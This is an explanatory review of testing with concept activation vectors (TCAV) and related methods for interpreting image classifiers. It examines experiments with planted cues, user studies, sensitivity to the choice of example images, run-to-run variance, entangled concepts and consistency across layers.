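To get closer to a ground truth, Kim and colleagues built a dataset of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a word written in each picture. In one version, the word always named the class, so a picture of a cab contained the word "cab". In other versions, they replaced the correct word with a random one in a share of the pictures. They trained four networks, each on a version with a different share of wrong captions. A network could learn to recognise the object, the caption or both.

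The researchers then tested the networks on pictures without captions. They concluded that a network relied on the object if it still classified these pictures well. For each class, they made one CAV from ordinary pictures and another from captioned pictures in which they had shuffled all the pixels outside the caption.

For cabs, all four networks were accurate without captions, and the TCAV score for the object was high in all of them. For cucumbers, accuracy without captions rose with the share of wrong captions, and so did the object's score. This was the strongest evidence in the 2018 paper because the researchers could compare the scores with the networks' behaviour. But accuracy without captions shows only that the object is enough for a correct answer, not how much the network relies on the caption when there is one. The comparison also covers only a few networks and two very distinct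 cues.

De Santis and colleagues repeated the experiment with a test in which the two cues conflict. They marked pictures of cucumbers, taxis and zebras with a coloured square containing the letter C, T or Z, and trained five networks on datasets in which 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 per cent of the pictures had such a tag. They gave each network 200 pictures per class with the wrong tag. If a network still named the object, the object must have mattered more to its answer than the tag.

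Accuracy fell as the share of tagged training pictures rose, most quickly for cucumbers, which the networks mistook for taxis because of the T. TCAV gave correct results for the network that had never seen tags. For the other four, it gave high scores to both objects and tags, although the balance between them had shifted greatly. The networks' design may have contributed to this, because they average their last convolutional layer over the whole picture, and if only a weighted sum follows, each CAV's score at that layer must be 0 or 1.

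The network trained only on tagged pictures also learned a strategy that the designers hadn't planned. It made little use of the Z and classified anything without a C or T as a zebra. A researcher who knew only the training data would have expected it to use the Z, so knowing how a dataset was built is not enough to establish what a network uses.

### The study of saliency maps

Kim and colleagues also used two of the caption networks, one trained with only correct captions and one with only random ones, to study how well people understand saliency maps. They recruited 50 people online. Each participant worked with one network and did six tasks, covering the three classes and two types of saliency map. In each task, the participant looked at four pictures with their maps and rated how important the object and the caption were to the network, on a ten-point scale.

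The participants identified the more important cue 52 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. They were very confident about as often when they were wrong as when they were right. Whenever one type of map led people to the correct cue, the other type did not.

The study is good evidence that people can misread saliency maps, but it doesn't show whether they would have understood TCAV scores any better, because the participants didn't work with them. It also relied on the same approximate ground truth as the caption experiment.

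### Diabetic retinopathy

Kim and colleagues also tested a network that grades photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness. The grades run from 0 (no disease) to 4 (the most severe form). Doctors base them on signs such as microaneurysms, which are tiny bulges in blood vessels, and scars from laser treatment.

At grade 4, TCAV gave high scores to the signs doctors use and a low score to one they don't. At grade 1, it gave a fairly high score to a type of aneurysm more typical of grade 2. This matched a known error of the network, which often graded mild cases as moderate. The doctor who advised the group said she would like the network to give this sign less weight at grade 1.

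Doctors know which signs a network *should* use, but the network may use different ones, so agreement with doctors at grade 4 is a weak test. The match with the network's error at grade 1 is more informative because the error is part of the network's own behavior. But this is a single match, with one expert, and the researchers didn't check whether removing this type of aneurysm from the photographs would correct the grade.

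*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) describes TCAV as an emerging but "largely research-focused" method for analysing tissue images, with reliability that depends heavily on the quality, number and variety of the concept examples.

### Restoring the size of the effect

The simplest repair keeps the sensitivities but replaces the yes/no votes with graded ones. Schnoor and colleagues use Φ(α*S*) for each vote, where *S* is the sensitivity and Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. This value rises smoothly from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 when the sensitivity is zero. A larger α makes the rise steeper, and for very large α the result is the ordinary TCAV score. With α = 1, turning the CAV in the worked example changes the vote of the picture at (1, 1) from 0.58 to 0.42, instead of from 1 to 0. The overall score changes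 from 0.58 to 0.43. Schnoor and colleagues also derive a value of α for which each vote is an estimate of the probability that the true sensitivity is positive.

A smooth vote still depends on the derivative, which describes only very small steps. In the worked example, the logit's slope changes along the CAV, so larger steps can have different effects. The next table compares the sensitivity with how much the logit changes after a step of length 1 along the CAV (0.8, 0.6), and with how much it falls after a step of length 1 in the opposite direction.

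| Activation | Sensitivity | Gain from a step forwards | Loss from a step backwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1.0 | 0.52 | 1.48 |
| (1, 1) | 0.2 | −0.28 | 0.68 |
| (1, 2) | −0.6 | −1.08 | −0.12 |
| (3, 0) | −0.2 | −0.68 | 0.28 |
| (0, 1) | 0.8 | 0.32 | 1.28 |
| **Share positive** | **0.6** | **0.4** | **0.8** |

All three columns are correct, but they measure different things. For the picture at (1, 1), adding more of the concept would lower the logit, even though the concept already in the picture has raised it. A user needs the loss from removing the concept to understand why the network made its prediction, and the gain from adding more to see how to change that prediction.

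*Integrated conceptual sensitivity* (ICS), the method of Schrouff and colleagues, starts from a baseline activation *a*′ that stands for missing information, such as the activation of a black image, and follows a straight line to the picture's real activation *a*. It then multiplies the distance covered in the direction of the CAV, (*a* − *a*′) · *v*, by the average sensitivity along the line. The backward step is the special case in which the baseline is the real activation minus some amount of the CAV, and the result is then the difference between the two outputs. Averaging ICS over a class gives a global score that retains the size of the effect.

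In the test with coloured bars, ICS was close to zero for colour and about plus or minus 50 per cent for orientation, as it should be. On photographs of basketball, the ordinary TCAV score was 1 for the ball, the hoop, the floor and the jersey, 0.91 for race and 0.85 for gender. ICS ranked the ball first and the hoop second, and its scores for race and gender were indistinguishable from those for CAVs trained on shuffled labels. The 2018 findings about aprons and ping-pong balls also rested on signs alone, so they could reflect effects too small to influence many predictions. Schrouff and colleagues caution that their result doesn't prove the basketball network is unbiased. ICS also depends on the chosen baseline, and its values can fall below 0.1 per cent when there are few concept pictures and the layer is wide.

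De Santis and colleagues add the location of the concept. Their method, Visual-TCAV, works in four steps:

- It computes a CAV as a difference of means and averages it over all positions in the picture, which leaves one weight per channel.
- It uses these weights to combine the picture's channels into a map of where the network detects the concept.
- It follows a straight line from an all-zero activation to the real one and calculates how much each part of the activation contributes to the logit.
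- It adds up the positive contributions, giving more weight to channels and positions that match the concept.

When a network labelled an ox "dalmatian", Visual-TCAV attributed more than half of the logit to the concept "spotted". In the experiment with tags, its results followed the networks' accuracy much more closely than TCAV's did, and it gave almost no weight to the Z that one network ignored. The evidence comes from the method's developers and from small networks with six convolutional layers. Visual-TCAV keeps only positive contributions, so it cannot show that a concept counted against a class. Its values for different concepts can overlap, so they don't add up to the whole prediction.

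### Explaining single predictions

A global score may do little to help someone predict what a network will do with a particular picture. Schrouff and colleagues asked 78 machine learning researchers and practitioners to guess whether a network would label each of 40 pictures "zebra". Those without explanations were right 69 per cent of the time. Those who saw global concept scores did no better, at 65 per cent. Those who also saw ICS values for each picture reached 82 per cent. The task favoured explanations of single pictures, and many of the pictures were deliberately difficult, such as a cross between a zebra and a donkey. On the 11 pictures that the network got wrong, the improvement was small and could have been chance.

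To explain a single prediction, Pfau and colleagues add a fixed multiple of the CAV to the picture's activation, run the rest of the network and record the change in the predicted probability. They trained a network on tissue images in which they had raised the contrast of all cancerous samples, then changed the contrast of test images by 3 per cent and measured how much each prediction changed, to obtain a ground truth. This test is more direct than one with captions because it measures the concept's effect on each image separately.

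At an early layer, their method correctly identified which of two images had the larger effect 92 per cent of the time, compared with 45 per cent for TCAV's conceptual sensitivity and 50 per cent for guessing. At three later layers, TCAV reached 68 to 70 per cent, so the derivative contains some information about single images. On clothing pictures with artificial textures, their method was correct only 64 per cent of the time and TCAV 53 per cent. The researchers found that most layers did not represent these textures in a consistent direction, which limits any method that uses CAVs.

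*Conceptual counterfactuals* explain a mistake by looking for the change in concepts that would correct it. Abid, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2022), in *Meaningfully Debugging Model Mistakes using Conceptual Counterfactual Explanations*, start with a library of 170 concepts and train a CAV for each. For a misclassified picture, an algorithm searches for weights *w* that minimise

*L*(*y*, *g*(*a* + *w*C)) + α|*w*|₁ + β|*w*|₂

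Here C contains the CAVs, each scaled to the largest amount of the concept in the training pictures. The function *g* returns the scores of all classes, and *L* is small when the network predicts the correct class *y*. The other two terms favour explanations with few concepts and small changes. The search cannot add a concept the picture already contains, remove one it lacks or exceed the scaled maximum. Without these limits, a large step could reach an activation that no picture would produce.

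The group tested the method on 20 networks with a planted flaw. One network, for example, had seen dogs only in snow, so it often failed to recognise dogs elsewhere. For each network, the researchers took 50 pictures without the planted cue, such as snow, and checked whether that cue was among the top three concepts in the explanation of each mistake.

| Method | Planted cue in the top three (% of mistakes) |
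|---|---|
| Conceptual counterfactuals | 95 |
| One concept at a time, full-sized step | 91 |
| CoCoX, an earlier counterfactual method | 73 |
| Random choice | 2 |
| Conceptual sensitivity | 0.3 |

The simpler version, which tries one concept at a time, did nearly as well as the full search, so most of the improvement over conceptual sensitivity seems to come from taking a step of realistic size. The poor result for sensitivity isn't a fair test of TCAV, which Abid and colleagues note was not designed for single inputs. They also used the layer just before the output, where a class logit's sensitivity to a concept is the same for every picture and so cannot explain why the network failed on a particular picture.

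The researchers also applied the method to a chest x-ray network trained only on frontal views. For all 150 misclassified side views they examined, the method ranked "lateral view" as the concept whose removal would help most. But it can only return concepts in its library. When the researchers left the planted cue out of the library, the method returned related concepts or ones that often appear with the cue.

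## How the choice of examples changes the result

A TCAV user chooses which concepts to test, which images represent each concept, and which comparison images to use. The usual significance test accounts only for the choice of comparison images.

### Which concepts to ask about

TCAV can only score a concept that someone has illustrated with examples. If a zebra classifier relies mainly on dry grass and the user tests only stripes, dots and hooves, the results won't reveal that reliance. Stripes may score close to 1 if their effect is weak but consistent. The survey *From Neural Activations to Concepts* (2023) lists having to prepare concept labels and images in advance as a drawback of CAVs.

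Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested this problem on networks known to rely on a misleading cue planted in their training data. They examined three types of explanation, including concept activation, and found them ineffective when the user did not know what the cue was. The explanations did worst on cues that are hard to see, such as a blurred background. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion and argues that some post-hoc explanations may detect unknown cues. For TCAV, however, part of the difficulty comes from the method itself, because a user who doesn't suspect blur has no reason to collect blurred pictures.

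One response is to test a large library of concepts, and some related methods use hundreds. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) studied how many concepts people can handle. They recruited 125 people online and showed them pictures along with explanations for four types of scene. Each explanation was a weighted sum of concepts, in which a visible bed might add points to "bedroom" and a sofa might subtract some. Participants ticked the concepts they saw, and the scene with the most points counted as their prediction of the network's answer. Another group saw ten example pictures per scene instead of concepts.

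| Explanation | Concepts recognised (%) | Median time per picture (seconds) | Correct predictions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7 | 17.4 | 64.8 |
| 16 concepts | 61.0 | 27.5 | 63.2 |
| 32 concepts | 56.8 | 46.2 | 63.6 |
| Example pictures | – | 11.6 | 60.0 |

Guessing would give 25 per cent correct predictions. The researchers used only pictures for which ticking the concepts correctly led to the right answer, so every error in the concept groups came from a participant missing a concept or ticking one wrongly. The advantage over example pictures is too small to be strong evidence, because accuracy varied widely between participants and the groups had only 25 to 50 members.

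The researchers also asked participants to choose between explanations with 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 concepts, and told them how many of the network's predictions each would explain correctly. Most participants (82 per cent) preferred 8, 16 or 32 concepts, and only 6 per cent wanted 64. Ramaswamy and colleagues therefore recommend an upper limit of 32. The participants had little experience of machine learning, and developers might accept longer explanations. Reading a list of TCAV scores is also a different task from ticking concepts in a picture. Still, testing every concept isn't a practical way to avoid missing some.

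Some concepts are also poor candidates because they are harder to recognise than the class they are meant to explain. Explaining "bedroom" by "bed" assumes that the network recognises beds and uses them to recognise bedrooms, which is less plausible if beds are harder to recognise. To check this assumption, Ramaswamy and colleagues trained a linear classifier for each concept on the features of a ResNet18 network. They scored the classifiers by normalised average precision, which allows comparisons between rare and common properties. A classifier scores 100 per cent when it ranks every picture with the property above every picture without it.

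For Broden, a widely used collection of labelled objects, parts, colours and textures, the median concept scored 7.6 per cent, compared with 37.5 per cent for the median scene class. For a collection of bird attributes, the median attribute scored 2.3 per cent and the median species 65.9 per cent. The researchers then took ten random scenes and the five concepts that an existing method ranked as most important for each. Of these 50 concepts, 36 were harder to learn than their scene. For example, "bathroom" scored 43.3 per cent, while its concepts ranged from 9.6 per cent for "screen door" to 39.9 per cent for "toilet".

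The comparison is uneven because the figures for classes come from networks trained on those classes, while some concept classifiers had little more than ten positive examples. A low figure for a concept may reflect a shortage of examples. A network could also use weak evidence of a toilet even if it can't detect toilets reliably. The result is a good reason to distrust an explanation based on "screen door", but it doesn't prove that the network ignores screen doors.

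### Which images stand for the concept

Two people testing the concept "dog" can collect very different pictures of dogs. To measure the effect of such differences, Ramaswamy and colleagues used three methods to explain the same ResNet18, which was trained to recognise 365 types of scene. They applied each method with two collections of labelled images, ADE20k (19,733 images) and Pascal (10,103 images), and changed only the collection.

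Their simplest method predicted the network's answer from the list of objects in each picture. It gave these top concepts for three of the scenes:

| Scene | With ADE20k | With Pascal |
|---|---|---|
| Ice hockey arena | grandstand, goal, ice rink, scoreboard | plaything, road |
| Cornfield | field, plant, sky, streetlight | tyre, sky, dog, water, signboard |
| Bedroom | bed, cup, tapestry, lamp, blind | bed, frame, wood, sofa, bedclothes |

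They also used NetDissect, which labels single units of a network with the concept they respond to most. Of 123 units, 60 received very different labels from the two collections according to the main text, and 69 according to the appendix. One unit was labeled a pool table detector with ADE20k and a horse detector with Pascal. A unit can respond to several concepts, but only 7 of the 69 responded strongly to both of their labels.

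For TCAV, the researchers computed two CAVs for each of 32 concepts, one from ADE20k and one from Pascal, at the layer just before the output. The classifiers worked well, with an average area under the ROC curve of 92 per cent for ADE20k and 88 per cent for Pascal, where guessing gives 50 and perfect ranking gives 100. Yet the two vectors for the same concept were nearly perpendicular. Their average cosine was 0.078 according to the paper's text and 0.087 according to its table, which is an angle of about 85 degrees. The highest cosine was 0.27, for "ceiling". For "sofa", it was −0.01, although both classifiers scored above 90 per cent.

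The vectors were somewhat similar, since 29 of the 32 cosines were positive, whereas unrelated directions would give about half. But they weren't similar enough to keep a TCAV score stable. If a class's gradient pointed in a random direction, two vectors 85 degrees apart would give sensitivities of opposite sign 47 per cent of the time. At this layer, a change of sign moves the score from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0. Real gradients aren't random, and Ramaswamy and colleagues compared the vectors but not the scores, so we don't know how often a user's conclusion would have changed.

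Two features of the experiment may have increased the disagreement. The researchers computed the CAVs with logistic regression, which gives weight to anything that helps cancel noise, and the noise probably differs between collections. They did not try the difference of means. Switching collections also changed the comparison images, which were the other pictures in the same collection, so the result reflects the whole set of examples, not just the concept images. It is still consistent with Sonthalia and colleagues' finding that a concept's direction in one kind of picture often does not fit another kind.

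The collections differ in obvious ways. Dogs appear in 12 per cent of Pascal images but in 0.5 per cent of ADE20k images. Pascal's bedroom images tend to show a person or an animal asleep on a bed, with little of the room visible, while ADE20k's show the whole room. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend choosing examples that resemble the network's training data, and conclude that an explanation holds only for images like those used to produce it.

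The researchers also propose a way to measure how closely a collection of images resembles the network's training data. They retrain the network's last layer on the new images to reproduce the network's own predictions. The retrained layer matched 75.7 per cent of the predictions with ADE20k and 63.7 per cent with Pascal. It matched 89.3 per cent for a bird classifier with test images similar to its training data. The researchers treat these figures as upper bounds on how much of a network a collection can explain, which is too strict because the original last layer would match every prediction on any collection. But a low figure is a sign that the images leave much of the network's behaviour undetermined.

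Altered concept images can change TCAV results too, so users should know where their images came from.

### Which comparison images to draw

The comparison images are usually random pictures similar to the network's training data (*Explaining Explainability*, 2024). In *Concept Activation Vectors*, Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025) call this choice "rather arbitrary" and warn that a CAV can depend strongly on it, as it does for some melanoma concepts. The kind of comparison image determines what the concept is contrasted with. Within that kind, the individual images are picked at random, which adds noise.

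Wenkmann and Garreau worked out how large this noise is. In their example, a user gets a TCAV score of 0.7 in one run and 0.5 in the next, with the same network and concept images. They keep the concept images fixed and increase the number of random comparison images, *N*. They measure a CAV's variability by its total variance, the sum of the variances of its entries over repeated draws of those images.

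The result is easiest to see when the CAV is a difference of means. The average activation of the concept images is constant, so all the variation comes from the average of the comparison images. Averaging *N* independent draws divides the variance by *N*, so the CAV's total variance is *V*/*N*, where *V* is the total variance of a single comparison image's activation. Using ten times as many comparison images reduces the variance by a factor of 10 and the typical error by a factor of about 3.2.

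Wenkmann and Garreau proved that CAVs from logistic regression follow the same 1/*N* rule when *N* is large. The proof assumes that the CAV converges to a fixed vector as *N* grows, that the comparison activations surround the average concept activation in every direction, and that extreme activations are rare. They derived similar results for the SVM and for concept activation regions. Conceptual sensitivity also follows the rule, because it is the dot product of the CAV and a fixed gradient.

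They tested the rule with *N* between 10 and 300 on four types of data:

- **Images.** They tested concepts such as "striped" and "dotted" on ResNet50 and three other image networks.
- **Tables.** A small network predicted from census data whether a person earned more than $50,000, and the concepts were "male" and "female".
- **Text.** The concepts were sets of positive, negative and neutral adjectives. The networks were a classifier of film reviews and SmolLM2, a small language model.
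- **Images with text.** They used the striped, zigzagged and dotted pictures again with CLIP and with LLaVA-1.5, a model that answers questions about images.

They computed 50 CAVs at each value of *N*, measured how much these varied, and repeated the procedure ten times. They report that the variance fell roughly as 1/*N* for all four types of data. The layer, the scaling of the activations and the strength of the classifier's penalty changed the amount of variation but not the general trend.

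The fitted curves differ greatly between methods, however. Each curve has the form *a*/*N* + *b*, where *b* is the part that remains however many comparison images are used. The table gives the values of these curves for the second block of ResNet50. Under an exact 1/*N* rule, the variance of the CAV would fall 30-fold.

| Method | Fall in the CAV's variance from *N* = 10 to *N* = 300 | Standard deviation of the TCAV score at *N* = 300 |
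|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 21-fold | 0.02 |
| Logistic regression | 7-fold | 0.04 |
| SVM | 1.6-fold | 0.06 |

The SVM's vector barely stabilised over this range, possibly because common software fits the SVM with a randomised search, which adds its own variation. Schmalwasser and colleagues, who redrew their comparison images 30 times, also describe the difference of means as more stable than the SVM.

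### Borderline inputs

The variance of the TCAV score often stops falling while the CAV is still becoming more stable. Wenkmann and Garreau attribute this to *borderline inputs*, whose conceptual sensitivity is zero or close to it, like the picture whose sensitivity changed sign in the earlier example with five zebra pictures.

Suppose random draws make each picture's sensitivity vary around its long-run value with a standard deviation of 2.5/√*N*. The table shows how often a run would give a negative sensitivity.

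| Long-run sensitivity | Negative with *N* = 25 (%) | Negative with *N* = 2,500 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 42 | 2 |
| 0 | 50 | 50 |

The sensitivity for the picture in the last row can fall on either side of zero by chance, however large *N* is. If a tenth of a class's pictures behave this way and their sensitivities all change sign together, the score jumps between two values 0.1 apart, such as 0.6 and 0.7.

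Wenkmann and Garreau offer this explanation for their observations without proving it. A sensitivity of exactly zero should be rare, and one only close to zero settles eventually, so in many cases the variance might start falling again at a much larger *N*. Borderline inputs may not be the only cause, either. At one layer of the film-review classifier, the fitted curve for logistic regression levelled off at a standard deviation of about 0.15, while the curve for the difference of means had a floor close to zero and reached 0.04 at *N* = 300.

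### Dividing a fixed budget

Averaging the scores of several runs reduces variance even when larger comparison sets do not. If each run uses its own random images, the average over *s* runs has 1/*s* the variance of a single run. Wenkmann and Garreau confirmed this by dividing 2,000 random images among different numbers of runs.

The fitted curves make it possible to work out why many small runs are better than one large run. With *R* images in total, each run gets *N* = *R*/*s* of them, and the variance of the average score is

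(*a*/*N* + *b*)/*s* = *a*/*R* + *b*/*s*

The first term depends only on the total number of images, so dividing them among several runs does not increase it. The second term, which comes from the floor, shrinks with every additional run. Based on the ResNet50 curve for logistic regression, a single run with 2,000 images would have a standard deviation of about 0.037, while the average of 20 runs with 100 images each would have a standard deviation of about 0.009.

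Wenkmann and Garreau therefore recommend averaging many runs, with a modest number of images each, when the goal is a stable TCAV score. For a stable vector, which someone might need to correct a network's bias, they recommend using the difference of means and as many comparison images as is practical. More runs take more computing time, and the user has to work out the best numbers of runs and images again for each network and layer.

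Very small runs can move the expected score closer to 0.5, an effect the formula does not include. In the table of signs above, the picture with a long-run sensitivity of 0.1 counts as positive in 58 per cent of runs with 25 images, but in 98 per cent of runs with 2,500. Averaging over many small runs does not remove this effect, because the average settles on the expected score for that value of *N*. Two scores are comparable only if they come from runs of the same size.

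An earlier attempt to stabilise CAVs also relied partly on averaging. Soni, Shah and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial TCAV*, used CAVs to retrieve images from a test set, such as pictures of cats with a CAV for "tail". Across 50 random seeds, the share of cat pictures they found with a VGG16 network ranged from 18 to 86 per cent. Their method slightly changes each input to raise the network's score for the class it already predicts, which pushes the concept and comparison examples apart. It then averages the vectors from ten classifiers.

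For "tail", the average share of pictures found rose from 52 to 81 per cent, and its standard deviation fell from 20.9 to 6.4 percentage points. For "fins", which should retrieve sharks, the share rose from 18 to 77 per cent and the standard deviation fell from 11.1 to 3.4. Averaging ten independent results would by itself divide the standard deviations by √10, giving 6.6 and 3.5, so averaging probably explains most of the drop in both.

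The higher share of pictures found is harder to interpret, because pushing pictures of fins towards the class "shark" may add other features of sharks to the vector, which could also raise that share. Soni and colleagues didn't report TCAV scores, and they used random numbers instead of photographs as comparison examples. Their results for "fur" are also identical for two networks, which looks like a copying error.

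### What averaging cannot correct

Averaging over many runs brings the score closer to its expected value for the chosen concept images and kind of comparison image, but it doesn't correct for bias in those choices. If every striped animal in the concept set stands on grass, each run measures stripes and grass together. Suppose that stripes raise the zebra logit by 1 and grass lowers it by 2. Moving along the combined direction then lowers the logit in almost every run, so averaging 500 runs gives a precise score that wrongly suggests stripes count against "zebra".

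Even a well-chosen concept set is a sample. In *α-TCAV*, Schnoor and colleagues therefore treat the concept images as random, like the comparison images, while other analyses keep them fixed. When the concept vector is computed as a difference of means, its total variance is *V*₊/*n* + *V*₋/*N*, where *n* and *N* are the numbers of concept and comparison images, and *V*₊ and *V*₋ are the total variances of the activations for a single image of each kind. If *n* is 50, drawing more comparison images or averaging more runs does not reduce the *V*₊/50 term.

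When Wenkmann and Garreau varied the number of concept images, larger sets generally gave more stable vectors and sensitivities on all four types of data, although the TCAV scores improved less regularly. They warn that a larger set can still represent the concept badly. To detect this error, the user has to repeat the test with concept images from a different source, such as striped fabric or zebras on bare ground, and check whether the score stays on the same side of 0.5.

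## Overlapping concepts, layers and image position

A CAV can be consistent across runs and still represent something other than its label. It may respond to a second concept, lead to a different conclusion in another layer, or depend on where the concept appears in the image. Nicolson, Schut and colleagues examined these problems in *Explaining Explainability*, using artificial images and networks trained on real photographs.

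### Pictures with known rules

The artificial pictures form a dataset called Elements. Each picture contains four simple objects, each with a colour, a shape and a texture. The simpler version has three colours, four shapes and three textures. A class is any combination of two or three of these properties, such as "striped triangles" or "solid red squares", which gives 69 classes. A picture belongs to every class that at least one of its objects fits.

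The researchers wrote the rule for each class, but a network could still follow a different one. They argue that this is unlikely when every combination is equally common and the network is almost perfectly accurate, because the network then cannot use colour to predict shape. On the larger version of Elements, a network with six convolutional layers classified 99.98 per cent of validation examples correctly.

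### Entangled concepts

A CAV is *entangled* if it responds to a concept other than the one on its label. Formally, a CAV *v* for red is entangled with triangles if *a*₊ · *v* > *a*₋ · *v* for every activation *a*₊ of a picture with a triangle and every activation *a*₋ of a comparison picture. A single exception breaks this condition, so in practice the researchers compare the average cosine similarity between CAVs and examine the distribution of the dot products.

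They trained networks on three versions of the dataset:

- **Independent:** every combination of colour, shape and texture is equally likely.
- **Partly linked:** only triangles can be red, but triangles can also be green or blue.
- **Always together:** all triangles are red, and nothing else is.

The CAVs for red and triangle had no positive similarity in the independent version and a small positive similarity in the partly linked version. When red and triangle always occurred together, their CAVs were almost as similar as two CAVs for the same concept.

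The concept examples explain at least part of this. Nicolson and colleagues built them from combinations that occur in each dataset, so in the partly linked version the examples of "red" show only red triangles. A CAV that separates them from random pictures will pick up the triangles too. In the always-together version, both concepts have the same kind of example pictures, so their CAVs would be nearly the same whatever the network had learned. The cosines therefore don't show how much the network itself merges the concepts.

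Concepts that exclude each other, such as red and green, had CAVs with negative cosines. The researchers conclude that the CAV for red also means "not green" and "not blue", and suggest that the network encodes this exclusion. But comparing each colour with random pictures could produce negative cosines even if the network represents the colours in perpendicular directions. Suppose a network has one unit for each colour, so the average activations for red, green and blue are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Random pictures average (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). The difference of means for red is then (2/3, −1/3, −1/3), and its cosine with the one for green is −0.5. With *k* equally common colours the cosine is −1/(*k* − 1), or −0.2 for six colours. This fits the weaker negative cosines that the researchers found in the six-colour version.

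### Does the network use red?

For the class "striped triangles", only stripes and triangles had high TCAV scores across several layers in the independent version. In the partly linked version, red also had high scores. Yet the network missed none of the 2,374 pictures, out of 5,000 in the test set, that contained striped triangles. Nicolson and colleagues infer that the network probably doesn't use red, and that red's score is high only because its CAV also contains "triangle".

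The perfect result shows that the network doesn't need red, since it also found the green and blue striped triangles. But red could still contribute. Suppose a network gives an object 3 points for stripes, 2 for being a triangle and 2 for being red, and reports a striped triangle if the total exceeds 4.5.

| Object | Occurs in the partly linked version | Points | Reported as striped triangle |
|---|---|---|---|
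| Red striped triangle | yes | 7 | yes |
| Blue striped triangle | yes | 5 | yes |
| Red spotted triangle | yes | 4 | no |
| Blue striped square | yes | 3 | no |
| Blue spotted triangle | yes | 2 | no |
| Blue spotted square | yes | 0 | no |
| Red striped square | no | 5 | yes, wrongly |

This network relies on red as much as on shape, so a high score for red would be correct. It still makes no mistakes on its dataset. Only a red striped square would reveal its reliance on red, and the partly linked version of the dataset contains none.

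Two further tests could distinguish the explanations. If red contributes, the logit should be higher for red striped triangles than for otherwise identical blue ones. It should also be higher for red striped squares than for blue striped squares, although the network might behave oddly on objects that weren't in its training data. The experiment shows that linked concepts make a TCAV score hard to interpret, but without one of these tests it doesn't establish that the score for red was wrong.

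### Should related concepts overlap?

For some purposes, overlap is desirable. Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2024), in *Understanding Inter-Concept Relationships in Concept-Based Models*, argue that the vector for "yellow head" should be closer to the one for "yellow neck" than to the one for "green tail". They first tested handwritten digits, where each digit always had its own colour. The CAV for every digit was closest to the CAV for its colour, and vice versa. As in the always-together version of Elements, this test is easy because the examples of both concepts are the same pictures.

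The results were worse on bird photographs with 112 labelled attributes and on dSprites, a set of simple artificial shapes. For each concept, the researchers listed the three concepts with the nearest vectors. The lists often changed when the researchers repeated the training with a new random seed, or when they added noise to the pictures and flipped 1 per cent of the concept labels. This is a demanding measure, because small changes in a vector can reorder neighbours that are almost equally close.

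Raman and colleagues also tested the similarities in a variant of the concept bottleneck model. They corrected some of the predicted concepts, as an expert might, and filled in the rest from the most similar corrected ones. On the bird photographs, this lowered accuracy by up to 10 per cent when the similarities came from CAVs or from the model's own concept vectors, but raised it when they came from how often the concepts occurred together in the labels. Such counts are well suited to guessing missing labels, so the comparison is weak evidence about whether CAVs suit their original purpose. The study did not examine TCAV scores.

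Anyone who wants to add or remove a single concept needs the opposite property. Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, studied photographs of celebrities in which beards and neckties often occur together. The CAVs for such pairs were similar, so adding "necktie" to a picture could also add a moustache. To separate the concepts, the researchers trained all the CAVs jointly with the objective

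*L* = *L*(CAV) + α‖CCᵀ − I‖²

The first term rewards vectors that fit their own concept. Each row of C is a CAV of length 1, so CCᵀ contains the cosines between all pairs, and the second term penalises any cosine other than zero. In two networks and on two datasets, the CAVs became almost perpendicular within 300 rounds of training and still separated pictures with and without their concepts nearly as well as before.

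Perpendicular vectors can still be wrong. If a network represents beards and moustaches in directions with a cosine of 0.6, making them perpendicular turns each by about 18 degrees on average. A vector can separate examples well despite such an error, or while still entangled with another concept. For example, a vector for "necktie" can do well partly by separating men from women. Erogullari and colleagues warn that a very large α would produce random perpendicular directions, and they offer a version of their method that puts more weight on chosen pairs.

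### Why layers can disagree

Nicolson and colleagues call two CAVs *consistent* if adding them in their respective layers has the same effect on the network. Let *f* be the function that turns an earlier layer's activation into a later layer's, and let *u* and *v* be the CAVs in the earlier and later layer. Consistency requires

*f*(*a* + *u*) = *f*(*a*) + *v* for every activation *a*.

Few functions satisfy this. Choose a matrix *M* with *Mu* = *v*, and let *g*(*a*) = *f*(*a*) − *Ma* be what remains of *f* after subtracting this linear part. Then

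*g*(*a* + *u*) = *f*(*a*) + *v* − *Ma* − *v* = *g*(*a*),

so *g* returns to the same value after every step of *u*. The function between the layers must therefore be linear plus a function that is periodic along the CAV. An example with one unit is *f*(*a*) = 2*a* + sin(2π*a*). A step of 1 always raises the output by 2, but a step of 0.5 can change it by anything from −1 to 3.

Most image networks instead contain ReLU functions, which replace negative numbers with zero. Adding 1 to inputs of −3, −0.5 and 2 changes a ReLU's output by 0, 0.5 and 1 respectively, so no single *v* fits all three. The researchers think a network is unlikely to contain a periodic part that repeats exactly along a CAV.

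The proof concerns exact equality for every possible activation, but TCAV scores can agree under much weaker conditions. By the chain rule, the sensitivity along *u* in the earlier layer equals the sensitivity along *Ju* in the later layer, where *J* is the matrix of derivatives of *f* for the given picture. The two layers agree on a picture if moving along *Ju* and moving along *v* change the logit in the same direction, and how often this happens can only be measured.

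For each concept-class pair, the researchers calculated the share *p* of layers in which the TCAV score was above the average for random CAVs. Their consistency score is |2*p* − 1|, which is 1 if all layers are on the same side of that average and 0 if they split evenly. They calculated it for the simple version of Elements and for a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

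| | Elements | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Combinations of concept and class | 690 | 96 |
| Mean consistency score | 0.841 | 0.868 |
| Score of 0.5 or less (% of combinations) | 23 | 14 |
| Even split (% of combinations) | 5.5 | 2.1 |

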